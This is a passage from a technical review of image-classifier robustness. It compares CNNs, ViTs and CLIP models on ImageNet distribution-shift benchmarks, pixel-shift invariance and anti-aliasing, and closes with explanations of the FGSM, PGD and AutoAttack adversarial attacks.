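| ImageNet-A | 200 | Downloaded photographs from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites, then kept those that a ResNet-50 got wrong | Difficulty for one particular network |

When a test set covers only some of the 1,000 classes, Taori and colleagues measure clean accuracy on the same classes so that the two scores are comparable. Bad labels don't explain the lower scores on these sets. People are about as accurate on ImageNet-V2 as on the original test images. ObjectNet has some doubtful labels, but a large drop in accuracy remains after allowing for them.

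### Effective robustness

As with mCE, a network's score on a shifted set partly reflects its clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues allow for this by asking how accurate a network with that clean accuracy would normally be. They take 78 networks trained on ImageNet-1K without any robustness method, convert each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), and fit a straight line:

logit(β(x)) = a · logit(x) + b

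Here x is clean accuracy and β(x) is the predicted accuracy on the shifted set. The logit scale stretches the ends of the range, so going from 90% to 91% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. A network's effective robustness is then

ρ = shifted accuracy − β(clean accuracy)

Suppose network A scores 80% on clean images and 75% on a shifted set, network B scores 90% and 76%, and the fitted line has a = 1 and b = −0.6. For A, the logit of 0.80 is 1.39. Subtracting 0.6 gives 0.79, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of 68.7%. A's actual accuracy on the shifted set is 6.3 points higher. The same steps predict 83.2% for B, and its actual accuracy is 7.2 points lower. A therefore has much higher effective robustness, even though B classifies more of the shifted images correctly.

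High effective robustness isn't always useful. One ResNet-50 in the testbed, trained on motion-blurred images, scores 1.5 points higher on ImageNet-V2 than expected from its clean accuracy. But the blur training cut that clean accuracy from about 76% to 67.5%, so the model still classifies fewer of the new photographs correctly than an ordinary ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much a method changes the accuracy of the same base network on shifted data.

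### Most networks lie near one line

For ordinarily trained networks, the line based on clean accuracy explains nearly all of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-V2 (r² = 1.00) and most of it on ObjectNet (r² = 0.95). The table gives effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 for models from the two older families, ResNet and Inception. Input sizes are usually 299 pixels for Inception-v3 and 224 for the ordinary ResNets.

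| Network | Parameters (millions) | Extra training images | Clean accuracy (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 6.8 | None | 69.8 | +1.01 |
| Inception-v3 | under 25 | None | 77.3 | +0.29 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | None | 76.1 | −0.77 |
| ResNet-101 | 44.6 | None | 77.4 | +0.01 |
| BiT-50 | 25.6 | ImageNet-21K | 80.4 | −0.63 |
| BiT-101, three times as wide | 388 | ImageNet-21K | 84.8 | −1.35 |
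| ResNet-101 | 44.6 | 300 million Google images | 79.2 | −0.23 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 1 billion Instagram images | 81.2 | +1.35 |
| ResNet-152 | 60 | 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2 | +2.09 |

Inception-v3 does slightly better than its clean accuracy predicts and ResNet-50 slightly worse, but the gap is too small to mean much, because ResNet-50 can vary as much between training runs. The testbed has several ResNet-50s from different teams, all trained on ImageNet-1K without a robustness method, and their effective robustness ranges from −0.77 to +0.31.

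Extra data helps some networks but not others. The ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images is slightly below the line, while a ResNet-50 trained on Instagram images is above it. More of the same data does not seem to improve effective robustness. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on fractions of ImageNet-1K, from a half down to one thirty-second, clean accuracy fell but effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 did not change. Removing classes had no effect on it either.

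Networks depart much further from the line on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions. Some networks trained on web images scored up to 29.1 points higher than the line predicts. But they may have seen many drawings in training, and Taori and colleagues did not know how many the Instagram collection contained. Web-trained networks may also have seen corruptions like those in ImageNet-C, so their results on that test are hard to interpret for the same reason.

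### ImageNet-A penalises ResNet-50

The ResNet-50 with the first PyTorch weights scores 0.0% on ImageNet-A, below the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 classes. It scores below chance because the set's creators discarded every photograph that their ResNet-50 classified correctly, and a network with similar weights misclassifies almost all of the rest.

This filtering makes the relationship between clean accuracy and ImageNet-A accuracy nonlinear. Networks with lower clean accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues found that above ResNet-50's clean accuracy, each extra percentage point brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A, so newer networks appear to improve very quickly. Scores also rose quickly on Swag, a language test built by adversarial filtering. The best model scored 59% when the test was published, and a new model reached 86% two months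 later.

ImageNet-A contains only images that ResNet-50 misclassified, so comparing ConvNeXt with ResNet-50 on it is biased against ResNet-50. The images may also be somewhat harder for other convolutional networks if those networks tend to make the same mistakes, although this would need a separate test. ConvNeXt and ViT can be compared more fairly with each other, since neither was used to select the images.

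### ConvNeXt-B with and without pretraining

Liu and colleagues also tested the networks from their ImageNet-C comparison on three of these sets.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Pretraining | Input (pixels) | Clean (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, old recipe | 25.6 | None | 224 | 76.1 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 24.1 |
| Swin-T | 28.3 | None | 224 | 81.2 | 21.6 | 41.3 | 29.1 |
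| ConvNeXt-T | 28.6 | None | 224 | 82.1 | 24.2 | 47.2 | 33.8 |
| Swin-B | 87.8 | None | 224 | 83.4 | 35.8 | 46.6 | 32.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.6 | None | 224 | 83.8 | 36.7 | 51.3 | 38.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.6 | ImageNet-21K | 384 | 86.8 | 62.3 | 64.9 | 51.6 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 350.2 | ImageNet-21K | 384 | 87.8 | 69.3 | 68.2 | 55.0 |

ConvNeXt-B scores 36.7% on ImageNet-A without pretraining and 62.3% with it, but the pretrained network also takes larger images and is tested without cropping their edges. On clean images, higher resolution alone adds 1.3 points and pretraining alone adds 2.0. Liu and colleagues don't report these effects separately for the shifted sets, so the 25.6-point gain on ImageNet-A can't be credited to pretraining alone.

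Most of that gain may reflect higher clean accuracy. Between ConvNeXt-T and ConvNeXt-B without pretraining, each extra point of clean accuracy comes with 7.4 points on ImageNet-A. Between the two ConvNeXt-Bs, the rate is only slightly higher, at 8.5. The rate rises more for drawings, from 2.4 points to 4.5 on ImageNet-R and from 2.6 to 4.5 on ImageNet-Sketch. These rates are rough because each comes from a single pair of networks, but the pattern is the same on the logit scale. Pretraining and higher resolution seem to help with drawings more than the gain in clean accuracy would suggest.

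Pretraining on ImageNet-21K can't fully explain the gain. In Taori and colleagues' testbed, several ResNets pretrained on the same collection had effective robustness near or below zero on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Either ConvNeXt's design and training recipe let it benefit more from the extra images, or the larger input accounts for part of the gain.

ConvNeXt and Swin use the same training data and resolution, and similar training recipes. ConvNeXt-B leads Swin-B by 0.9 points on ImageNet-A, 4.7 on ImageNet-R and 5.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, although their clean accuracies differ by only 0.4 points. This is reasonable evidence that ConvNeXt handles drawings better than Swin. It is weaker evidence against attention in general, because RVT-S, a transformer designed for robustness, scores slightly higher than ConvNeXt-T on all three sets.

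There is little evidence on how Inception performs on these sets. Rahman and Lee (2023), in *Out of Distribution Performance of State of Art Vision Model*, report 5.7% on ImageNet-A, 38.1% on ImageNet-R and 26.8% on ImageNet-Sketch for Inception-v3. Their ConvNeXt scores 35.8%, 51.7% and 38.2%, close to Liu and colleagues' results for ConvNeXt-B without pretraining. But they list its clean accuracy as 87.8%, which is the figure for the pretrained ConvNeXt-XL. If the clean accuracies and the scores on the shifted sets come from different weights, they can't be used to calculate effective robustness.

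### ViT and ConvNeXt with the same pretraining data

When two networks have the same clean accuracy, the line predicts the same shifted accuracy for both. Any difference between their shifted scores is then a difference in effective robustness, and there is no need to fit a line. Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, compared two pairs that come close to this:

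| Network | Parameters (millions) | Pretraining | Final training on ImageNet-1K | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 87 | ImageNet-21K | Yes | 85.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 | ImageNet-21K | Yes | 85.5 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 87 | LAION-400M | No | 67.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B, CLIP | 89 | LAION-400M | No | 66.3 |

All four take 224-pixel images. The CLIP networks are not fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K and classify a picture by matching it to the class names.

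Vishniakov and colleagues tested both pairs on seven sets, including ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. On average, ViT and ConvNeXt performed about equally well in each pair. The paper's conclusion calls the supervised ConvNeXt more robust than the supervised ViT, which is hard to reconcile with that result. The training recipes also differ, since this ViT comes from DeiT III, an improved version of the DeiT recipe. A better recipe for one model could hide a small architectural advantage in the other. Still, with data and clean accuracy held equal, neither design is clearly more robust than the other on these sets.

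The type of training has a larger effect. Both CLIP networks beat the supervised ones on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, even though their clean accuracy is more than 18 points lower. The supervised networks do better on most of the other sets. The CLIP networks are overconfident on ImageNet-R, so their higher accuracy there doesn't make their confidence scores more reliable.

PUG-ImageNet is a set of realistic computer-generated pictures in which researchers control properties such as pose, size and texture. Vishniakov and colleagues found that ConvNeXt beat ViT on nearly every property, with both kinds of training. This is a clear exception to the general tie between the two models, though it applies to rendered objects rather than photographs or drawings.

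Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, compared many more networks by the share of clean accuracy each keeps under natural shifts. Among the CLIP networks that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, ResNet-50 kept 70.7% and ViT-B/32 kept 76.7%. But ViT-B/32 is much larger and has higher clean accuracy (63.3% against 59.8%). Networks with higher clean accuracy tend to keep a larger share of it even if their effective robustness is zero, so this gap can't be attributed to attention.

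A ViT-L/16 trained without captions, on a dataset that Feuer and colleagues put at 300 million images, has a clean accuracy of 85.2% but keeps only 66.2% of it. The much smaller ResNet-50 trained on captions keeps a larger share. Captioned web images differ from labelled photographs in several ways, and a 2022 study by Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's robustness mainly to the diversity of its training images.

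### DINOv3

Since 2025, researchers have been able to compare ViTs and ConvNeXts that share a much larger training set. These models belong to DINOv3, a family of self-supervised backbones, which learn from images without labels or captions. *UltraBench 2* (2026) describes how Siméoni and colleagues first trained a network with 7 billion parameters on 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts. They then distilled it into smaller ViTs and ConvNeXts by training each one to reproduce the large network's outputs. ViT-B/16 has 86 million parameters and ConvNeXt-B has 89 million, so the two are closely matched in size as well as data. The large versions are less closely matched in size, with 307 million parameters for ViT-L/16 and 198 million for ConvNeXt-L.

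Even the closely matched pair doesn't isolate architecture completely. The 7-billion-parameter network is a ViT, so the small ConvNeXt is trained to imitate a network from the other family. If it did worse than the small ViT on ObjectNet, for example, the cause could be the imitation rather than convolution. DINOv3 also learned from Instagram images. ResNets and ResNeXts trained on Instagram were among the networks furthest above the line on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch in Taori and colleagues' testbed, so a high DINOv3 score on those sets could come from the data rather than from learning without labels.

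*UltraBench 2* tests how well four of these networks adapt to a new task on ultrasound scans, either by training a small classifier on their features or by fine-tuning them. Because both methods use ultrasound images for training, the results don't place the networks on the ImageNet accuracy line.

### Rankings can change as a shift gets stronger

Each natural-shift set tests roughly one degree of shift, so the best model there may not be the best under a milder or stronger shift. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, using handwritten digits with ten levels of added noise. They used more than 20 training algorithms to train small convolutional networks, with about 0.37 million parameters, on clean digits and digits with the weakest noise, then tested the networks at every level.

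The networks that did best at level 4 lost more than ten points of accuracy at level 5. Rankings also changed. At level 4, the best networks trained with the CAD algorithm scored 94.1%, slightly ahead of 93.2% for those trained with a version of Mixup, but at level 6 the CAD networks scored 58.6% and the Mixup networks 69.2%. The larger ResNet-50, with ordinary training, also fell from 97.4% at level 4 to 54.8% at level 6.

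These results show that one test set is not enough to rule out ViT and ConvNeXt swapping ranks on a harder version of ObjectNet, but noisy digits are too different from natural photographs to show that they would. The same team found that CLIP networks adapted to a new task could lose more accuracy under a very mild shift than networks trained from scratch, if the shift was rare in CLIP's pretraining data. Training the CLIP networks further on the unfamiliar shift made them considerably more robust.

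## Shifts, rotations and changes of scale

Turning a camera by a tiny angle between two photographs shifts the image by about a pixel. The photographs look identical, but the shift can change a network's prediction. Inception, ResNet and ConvNeXt are sensitive to such shifts because they downsample their feature maps, which undermines the protection that convolution should provide.

### How skipping positions breaks a convolution

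A convolution applies the same filter everywhere, so moving the image one pixel to the right moves the output one pixel to the right, with its values unchanged except at the edges. Researchers call this shift equivariance. A classifier needs shift invariance, where the output stays the same wherever the object is. ResNet and ConvNeXt average their feature grid over all positions before the final layer. If the grid is equivariant, this makes the result shift-invariant, because moving values around does not change their average.

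The trouble starts when a layer skips positions. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives an example with a row of eight values:

0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1

Max pooling in pairs keeps the larger value of each pair, so it turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the row one position to the left, with the first value moving to the end, gives 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, which the same pooling turns into 1, 1, 1, 1. The average of the pooled values rises from 0.5 to 1, so averaging later in the network can't remove the effect of the shift.

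Max pooling first takes the maximum of every neighbouring pair, which gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. This step is equivariant. Pooling then discards every other value, so the result depends on where it starts. The row of maxima varies too quickly for half as many samples to capture it. This is aliasing, which also makes wheels appear to spin backwards in films.

Zhang's remedy is to blur the maxima before dropping every other one. The blur replaces each maximum with a weighted average of itself (weight 1/2) and its two neighbours (weight 1/4 each), which gives 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75 and so on. Keeping every other value then gives either 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 or 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, depending on which value is kept first. The two rows still differ, but less than without the blur, and they have the same average.

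Layers that skip positions keep some shift equivariance. After one layer with stride 2, shifting the input by an even number of pixels still shifts the output by half that number, and each further halving of the grid doubles the size of the shift required. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, give the general rule that a convolutional network with global averaging is invariant to shifts by any multiple of the product of its strides if the image wraps around at its edges. GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt all reduce 224 pixels per side to 7 positions, so the product is 32 and their designs don't guarantee invariance to a one-pixel shift.

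### ViT's squares and ConvNeXt's stem

ViT's first layer moves across the image 16 pixels at a time. When the image shifts one pixel sideways, each 16 by 16 square loses one column of pixels and gains another. This replaces 48 of the square's 768 colour values, and the rest move to positions where different weights multiply them, so all 196 tokens can change. A shift of exactly 16 pixels passes each square's content intact to the next token, but that token has a different position code, so ViT's output can still change. ViT has to learn from its training images to ignore shifts.

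ConvNeXt first divides the image into squares of 4 by 4 pixels. A one-pixel shift replaces 12 of the 48 colour values in each square, while a four-pixel shift moves the whole 56 by 56 grid by one position. Three later layers each halve the grid's width and height, so the shift that moves the grid by exactly one position grows to 8, then 16, then 32 pixels. ConvNeXt has no position embeddings, so a 32-pixel shift changes only what happens at the edges.

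### Consistency and worst-case spatial accuracy

Consistency is the share of predictions that stay the same after a random shift. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, define it as

consistency = E[f(I) = f(T(I, Δ))]

where I is an image, T(I, Δ) is the same image shifted by Δ, f is the predicted label, and E is the share of cases, over all images and random shifts, in which the two labels agree. Zhang compares two random shifts of the same image instead. A network that labelled every picture "tabby cat" would have perfect consistency, so the measure means little without clean accuracy.

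Worst-case spatial accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every shift or rotation in a given range, so an image with one error among hundreds of positions counts as a failure. Shifman and Weiss use a variant that counts the images whose predicted label never changes, whether or not it is correct.

How a test handles the edges of the image also matters. In a cyclic shift, pixels that leave on one side reappear on the other. In a realistic shift, the tester takes a slightly different crop from a larger picture, so new content enters the frame. Cyclic shifts are easier to analyse mathematically, but realistic shifts are the kind cameras produce.

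### Finding the worst rotation

An attacker who can rotate and shift an image chooses an angle θ and two offsets, δu and δv. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* writes the new position of a point (u, v) as

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

Rotating a 224-pixel image by 15 degrees leaves its centre in place but moves its corners by about 41 pixels. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) extends the attack to six parameters, adding scaling and cropping, and uses gradients to search for the worst combination.

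Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) found in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that gradient methods can't reliably find the worst rotations and shifts. This is probably because the network's error rises and falls many times as the angle changes, so gradient ascent gets stuck at a local maximum. A grid search avoids this by trying every combination, which is feasible with only three numbers to choose (the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift). An attack on the pixel values of a 224×224 colour image has 150,528 numbers to choose, too many for a grid search.

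*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) tests 775 versions of every image, combining five values for each of the two offsets with 31 rotation angles (5 × 5 × 31). A finer grid of 7,500 versions lowered accuracy only slightly more, so the coarse grid had missed few failures. A worst-case score from a gradient search alone may overstate robustness.

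Engstrom and colleagues report that training on randomly rotated and shifted images helps only a little. They got much better results by training the network on the worst cases and combining its predictions over several transformed copies of a test image.

### Shifts of one to nine pixels

Shifman and Weiss tested realistic shifts on 1,000 ImageNet images, chosen so that every 224-pixel crop kept the object in view. ResNet-50 and the ConvNeXts had ordinary supervised training on ImageNet. DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, is a ViT trained on a much larger collection of unlabeled images.

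| Network | Accuracy (%) | Consistency, 1 pixel (%) | Consistency, 9 pixels (%) | Label never changes, 1 pixel (%) | 3 pixels | 5 pixels | 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 94.5 | 91.6 | 86.5 | 78.2 | 74.1 | 69.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3 | 96.1 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 82.4 | 78.8 | 75.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5 | 97.9 | 96.3 | 94.4 | 89.8 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| DINOv2 | 84.1 | 97.6 | 95.9 | 93.5 | 88.5 | 86.3 | 84.2 |

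A random shift of nine pixels changes ResNet-50's label 8.4% of the time, but for 30.2% of images, at least one shift of up to nine pixels changes it. The similarly sized ConvNeXt-T does better at every distance, by 3.3 points at one pixel and 5.4 at nine, though its training recipe may account for some of that lead. ConvNeXt-L, which has seven times as many parameters as ConvNeXt-T, does better still. Shifman and Weiss point out that more accurate networks tend to have more stable labels, so these scores partly reflect accuracy.

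They also ran a stricter test on the backbone's features. For each image, they found the one with the most similar features among about 1,300 others of the same class, then checked whether any one-pixel shift changed which one was most similar. The match stayed the same for 37.2% of test images with an ordinary supervised ViT, 46.3% with ResNet-50, 59.2% with ConvNeXt-T, 62.4% with DINOv2 and 65.6% with ConvNeXt-L. Their headline finding, that a one-pixel shift can significantly alter the representation of about 40% of images in leading models, comes from this test, so it describes changes in features rather than in predicted labels.

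The supervised ViT's low score fits the argument about its large patches, but DINOv2 also divides images into patches and beats ConvNeXt-T. Training and size evidently make a big difference to a ViT's stability, though DINOv2's very large training set did not make it fully stable under one-pixel shifts.

### Larger shifts, scale and resolution

Vishniakov and colleagues tested their two matched pairs of ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16 on much larger changes. They shifted the crop along the longer side of the photograph, enlarged the image before taking a central crop, or changed the input resolution. The table gives accuracy on the ImageNet validation images.

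| Network | Pretraining | Unaltered (%) | Shift of 30 pixels | Shift of 100 pixels | Enlarged 2 times | Enlarged 3 times | 112-pixel input | 336-pixel input | 640-pixel input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21K | 85.5 | 85.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 | 68.5 | 78.1 | 85.8 | 81.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K | 85.5 | 85.2 | 82.6 | 70.6 | 54.8 | 69.5 | 84.2 | 74.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B, CLIP | LAION-400M | 66.3 | 65.7 | 61.8 | 50.4 | 33.3 | 51.5 | 59.7 | 18.9 |
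| ViT-B/16, CLIP | LAION-400M | 67.0 | 66.6 | 62.2 | 52.5 | 36.1 | 39.1 | 65.4 | 51.9 |

All four networks look stable under shifts, and Vishniakov and colleagues describe them as robust. This is compatible with Shifman and Weiss's results because a shift turns some correct predictions into errors and some errors into correct predictions, and these changes nearly cancel out in the average accuracy. The predicted label would still flicker visibly on a video.

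The supervised networks differ much more clearly when images are enlarged. At three times the size, the crop covers only a ninth of the original area, so every network loses information. ConvNeXt-B loses 17.0 points and ViT-B/16 loses 30.7. The gap is similar for smaller networks, with ConvNeXt-T losing 19.7 points and ViT-S/16 losing 34.5. Among CLIP-trained networks, ViT-B/16 holds up slightly better than ConvNeXt-B, but ConvNeXt does better again among larger CLIP networks trained on LAION-2B.

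The results for changes in resolution are even less regular. Reducing images to 112 pixels leaves ViT-B/16 with 49 tokens instead of 196 and requires interpolating its position embeddings. Its accuracy drops by 16.0 points, compared with 7.4 for the supervised ConvNeXt-B. The supervised ConvNeXt-B also does better at 640 pixels, but the CLIP version falls to 18.9%, and the supervised ConvNeXt-T falls from 82.9% to 21.1%. Vishniakov and colleagues are right that their supervised ConvNeXt-B tolerates these changes better than their supervised ViT-B/16, but convolution alone can't be the reason, since other ConvNeXts do so badly.

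### Anti-aliased networks

Zhang added blur filters to ResNet-50's downsampling layers, except for the first strided convolution, where they would have added too much computation. With the widest filter, consistency rose from 89.2% to 91.3% and clean accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%. Doubling the depth, from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101, raised consistency by only 0.6 points. The filters also lowered ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.4% to 73.4%, and its predictions changed between successive frames of a slowly rotating image 5.7% of the time instead of 6.8%.

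Ordinary training doesn't seem to produce this remedy. When Zhang let training adjust the blur filters of a small network, accuracy held steady but consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3%. Training rewards correct labels and has no separate reward for stable ones.

The revised version of *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) gives a less favorable assessment of anti-aliasing. On images unlike those in the training set, a one-pixel shift still had up to a 20% chance of changing an anti-aliased network's prediction.

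Blurring is harder to apply to a ViT, because a filter strong enough for 16-pixel steps would remove most of the fine detail. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) instead shrinks the image in several smaller steps, with a filter at each one. It also drops the position codes, and it replaces ordinary self-attention because self-attention breaks equivariance when the image moves by a fraction of a token.

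Their attention compares channels rather than tokens, by multiplying a query channel by a key channel at every position and adding up the products. A cyclic shift moves both channels together, so the sum stays the same. These sums determine how the network mixes the value channels, which shift with the image, so the output shifts with it too.

They built this into XCiT, a transformer that already used channel attention. They trained the small version, which has 26 million parameters, on ImageNet-1K at 224 pixels for 400 epochs. The table compares it with the original XCiT and with adaptive sampling, an earlier method that chooses which positions to keep based on the image content. In Zhang's example, adaptive sampling could always keep the row with the larger total, so it would return 1, 1, 1, 1 both before and after the shift.

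| XCiT-Small | Clean accuracy (%) | Consistency, whole pixels (%) | Consistency, half pixels (%) | Worst case, whole pixels up to 6 (%) | Worst case, half-pixel steps up to 3 pixels (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0 | 91.4 | 89.8 | 70.9 | 71.3 | 69 |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 81.3 | 78.2 | 98 |
| Alias-free | 81.8 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 81.3 | 81.1 | 487 |

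The alias-free network loses almost no accuracy in the worst case, but it takes seven times as long to train as the original. The shifts in this table are cyclic, but the alias-free network also beat the other two XCiTs, Swin-T, ViT-B and a convolution-transformer hybrid called CvT under realistic shifts of up to six pixels. ViT-B lost the most accuracy when the crop moved by whole pixels, but it withstood shifts of a fraction of a pixel better than Swin-T, CvT and the original XCiT.

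Shifman and Weiss found the same weakness in an alias-free ConvNeXt-T from 2023. Cyclic shifts never changed its prediction, but for 12.3% of images at least one realistic shift of up to nine pixels did. Their remedy, which works with any trained network, scores every 140 by 140 crop of a 224-pixel image with a fixed formula, and the network classifies only the highest-scoring one. After a small shift, the same crop usually still scores highest, so the network receives identical pixels.

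There are 85 possible crop positions in each direction. If the highest score is equally likely to fall anywhere, the chance that no shift of up to Δ pixels changes the crop is at least

((85 − 2Δ) / (85 + 2Δ))²

For one pixel, this is (83/87)², or 91.0%. The measured results are better because a network often gives two different crops the same label. With one version of the scoring formula, the share of labels that stay the same under every one-pixel shift rises from 93.5% to 98.8% for DINOv2 and from 94.4% to 98.5% for ConvNeXt-L. Accuracy falls by 1.7 points for DINOv2 but by 4.5 for ConvNeXt-L, so the small loss that Shifman and Weiss claim does not apply to every backbone.

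### The claimed cost in adversarial robustness

Singla and colleagues argue that shift invariance makes a network easier to fool with small changes to pixel values. Their simplest example has two grey images of d pixels each, one with a white dot and the other with a black dot. Grey pixels have the value 0, white 1 and black −1.

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If it can rely on the dot's position, it can put all its weight on that pixel, and an attacker has to change the pixel by 1 to reach the boundary between the classes. A shift-invariant linear classifier has to label the dot correctly wherever it is, and the safest way to do this is to weight all pixels equally. Then only the total brightness counts. The attacker can subtract 1/d from every pixel, which brings the total from 1 to 0. The size of this change, measured as the square root of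 the sum of squared pixel changes, is

√(d × (1/d)²) = 1/√d

For a 224 by 224 image, that is 1/224, or about 0.0045. Singla and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide two-layer convolutional network with global averaging has the same decision boundary, and a real trained network behaved much as predicted.

The proof doesn't cover every shift-invariant classifier. A rule that adds the brightest pixel value to the darkest and checks the sign also ignores the dot's position, and an attacker would need a change of about 0.71 to defeat it, however large the image. Singla and colleagues' experiments with artificial data also gave mixed results. On random patterns, the average change needed to fool a shift-invariant network was 0.033, compared with 0.113 for a fully connected network, in which every unit has a separate weight for every pixel. On sine waves, the shift-invariant network was harder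 to fool, at 0.272 against 0.129. Invariance seems to do harm when it brings the classes closer together, and whether it does so depends on the data.

Their best-controlled test on real images used handwritten digits and a network with one convolutional layer. Changing only the padding around the image raised consistency from 18% to 98%, and the more consistent networks were easier to attack. This result supports the claim, but the network was far simpler than ResNet-50.

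On ImageNet, the evidence comes from comparing different designs. AlexNet has a consistency of about 78%, while the other convolutional networks compared are all above 85%, and its accuracy falls more slowly under attack. Among networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, ViT-B/16 has a consistency of 83.5% and ViT-B/32 78.1%, compared with 87.2% for BiT-50 and 88.3% for BiT-101. The two ViTs were much more robust to the attacks than the two BiT networks.

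AlexNet differs from ResNet in far more than consistency. Its clean accuracy is only 56.6%, it is shallower, and it has large fully connected layers and no batch normalisation. Singla and colleagues partly address the last difference by showing that VGG networks without batch normalisation are also easier to attack than AlexNet. The ViTs share the BiT networks' pretraining data, but they use attention, have two to three times as many parameters, and differ in their stems, activations and normalisation. Any of these differences could affect robustness. The proofs also concern cyclic shifts, whereas the ImageNet consistency scores come from Zhang's test, which moves the crop.

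Attacking Zhang's ResNet-50 with and without its blur filters would be a cleaner test. The two versions differ in consistency by about two points but have the same number of learned weights and the same training data and schedule.

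## Gradient-based attacks on ordinarily trained networks

Training changes a network's weights to reduce its loss, which measures how wrong its answers are. An attacker with a copy of the network can instead keep the weights fixed and change an image's pixels to increase the loss. This is a white-box attack, because it uses the network's own gradients. Ordinarily trained networks, whose training included no adversarial examples, have almost no defence against it.

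The loss for one image is usually the cross-entropy, −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. It is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image has one entry for every colour value. A positive entry means raising the value slightly would increase the loss, and a negative entry means lowering it slightly would.

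### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once and moves every colour value by the full budget ε:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here L(x, y) is the loss for image x with correct label y, ∇L is its gradient, and "sign" replaces each entry with +1 or −1.

Each change has little effect alone, but the effects add up. Suppose the loss is equally sensitive to all 150,528 colour values of a 224×224-pixel image and responds in proportion to the size of each change. FGSM then raises the loss by 150,528 times the effect of changing one value. Random noise of the same size moves about half the values in the wrong direction, so most of the effects cancel, and the typical total is √150,528, or about 388, times the effect of changing one value. In this simplified case, the attack is about 388 times as effective as the noise.

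Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, give the rule as

x(t+1) = Π[x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y))]

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest permitted value. The table follows the second step of PGD on three pixels of a grey image, with values from 0 to 255, a budget of 4 and a step size of 3.

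| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 100 | 150 | 254 |
| Permitted range | 96 to 104 | 146 to 154 | 250 to 255 |
| Value after the first step | 103 | 147 | 255 |
| Gradient at this point | +0.8 | −0.02 | −0.3 |
| Value after moving by 3 | 106 | 144 | 252 |
| Value after projection | 104 | 146 | 252 |

Pixel B moves as far as pixel A, although its gradient is 40 times smaller, because each step uses only the gradient's sign. Pixel C increased in the first step, but its gradient has since changed sign, so PGD now decreases it. FGSM uses only the first gradient and would have left the pixels at 104, 146 and 255.

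### AutoAttack

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Researchers can't test every change, so they run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that this gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might make the network misclassify some of those images.

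RobustBench, their public leaderboard, reduces this problem by testing every network with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks:

1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the cross-entropy loss.
2. The same attack with a loss based on the ratio of differences between the network's class scores. Multiplying all the scores by the same number doesn't change this loss.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label.
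4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the model still classifies correctly, and counts an image as correct only if all four fail. It can find failures that a long run of PGD misses. For an adversarially trained ResNet-101, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports 46.5% accuracy after 100 steps of PGD and 42.2% under AutoAttack. Both tests used a budget of 4/255, the RobustBench standard for ImageNet.

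### FGSM can reverse a ranking

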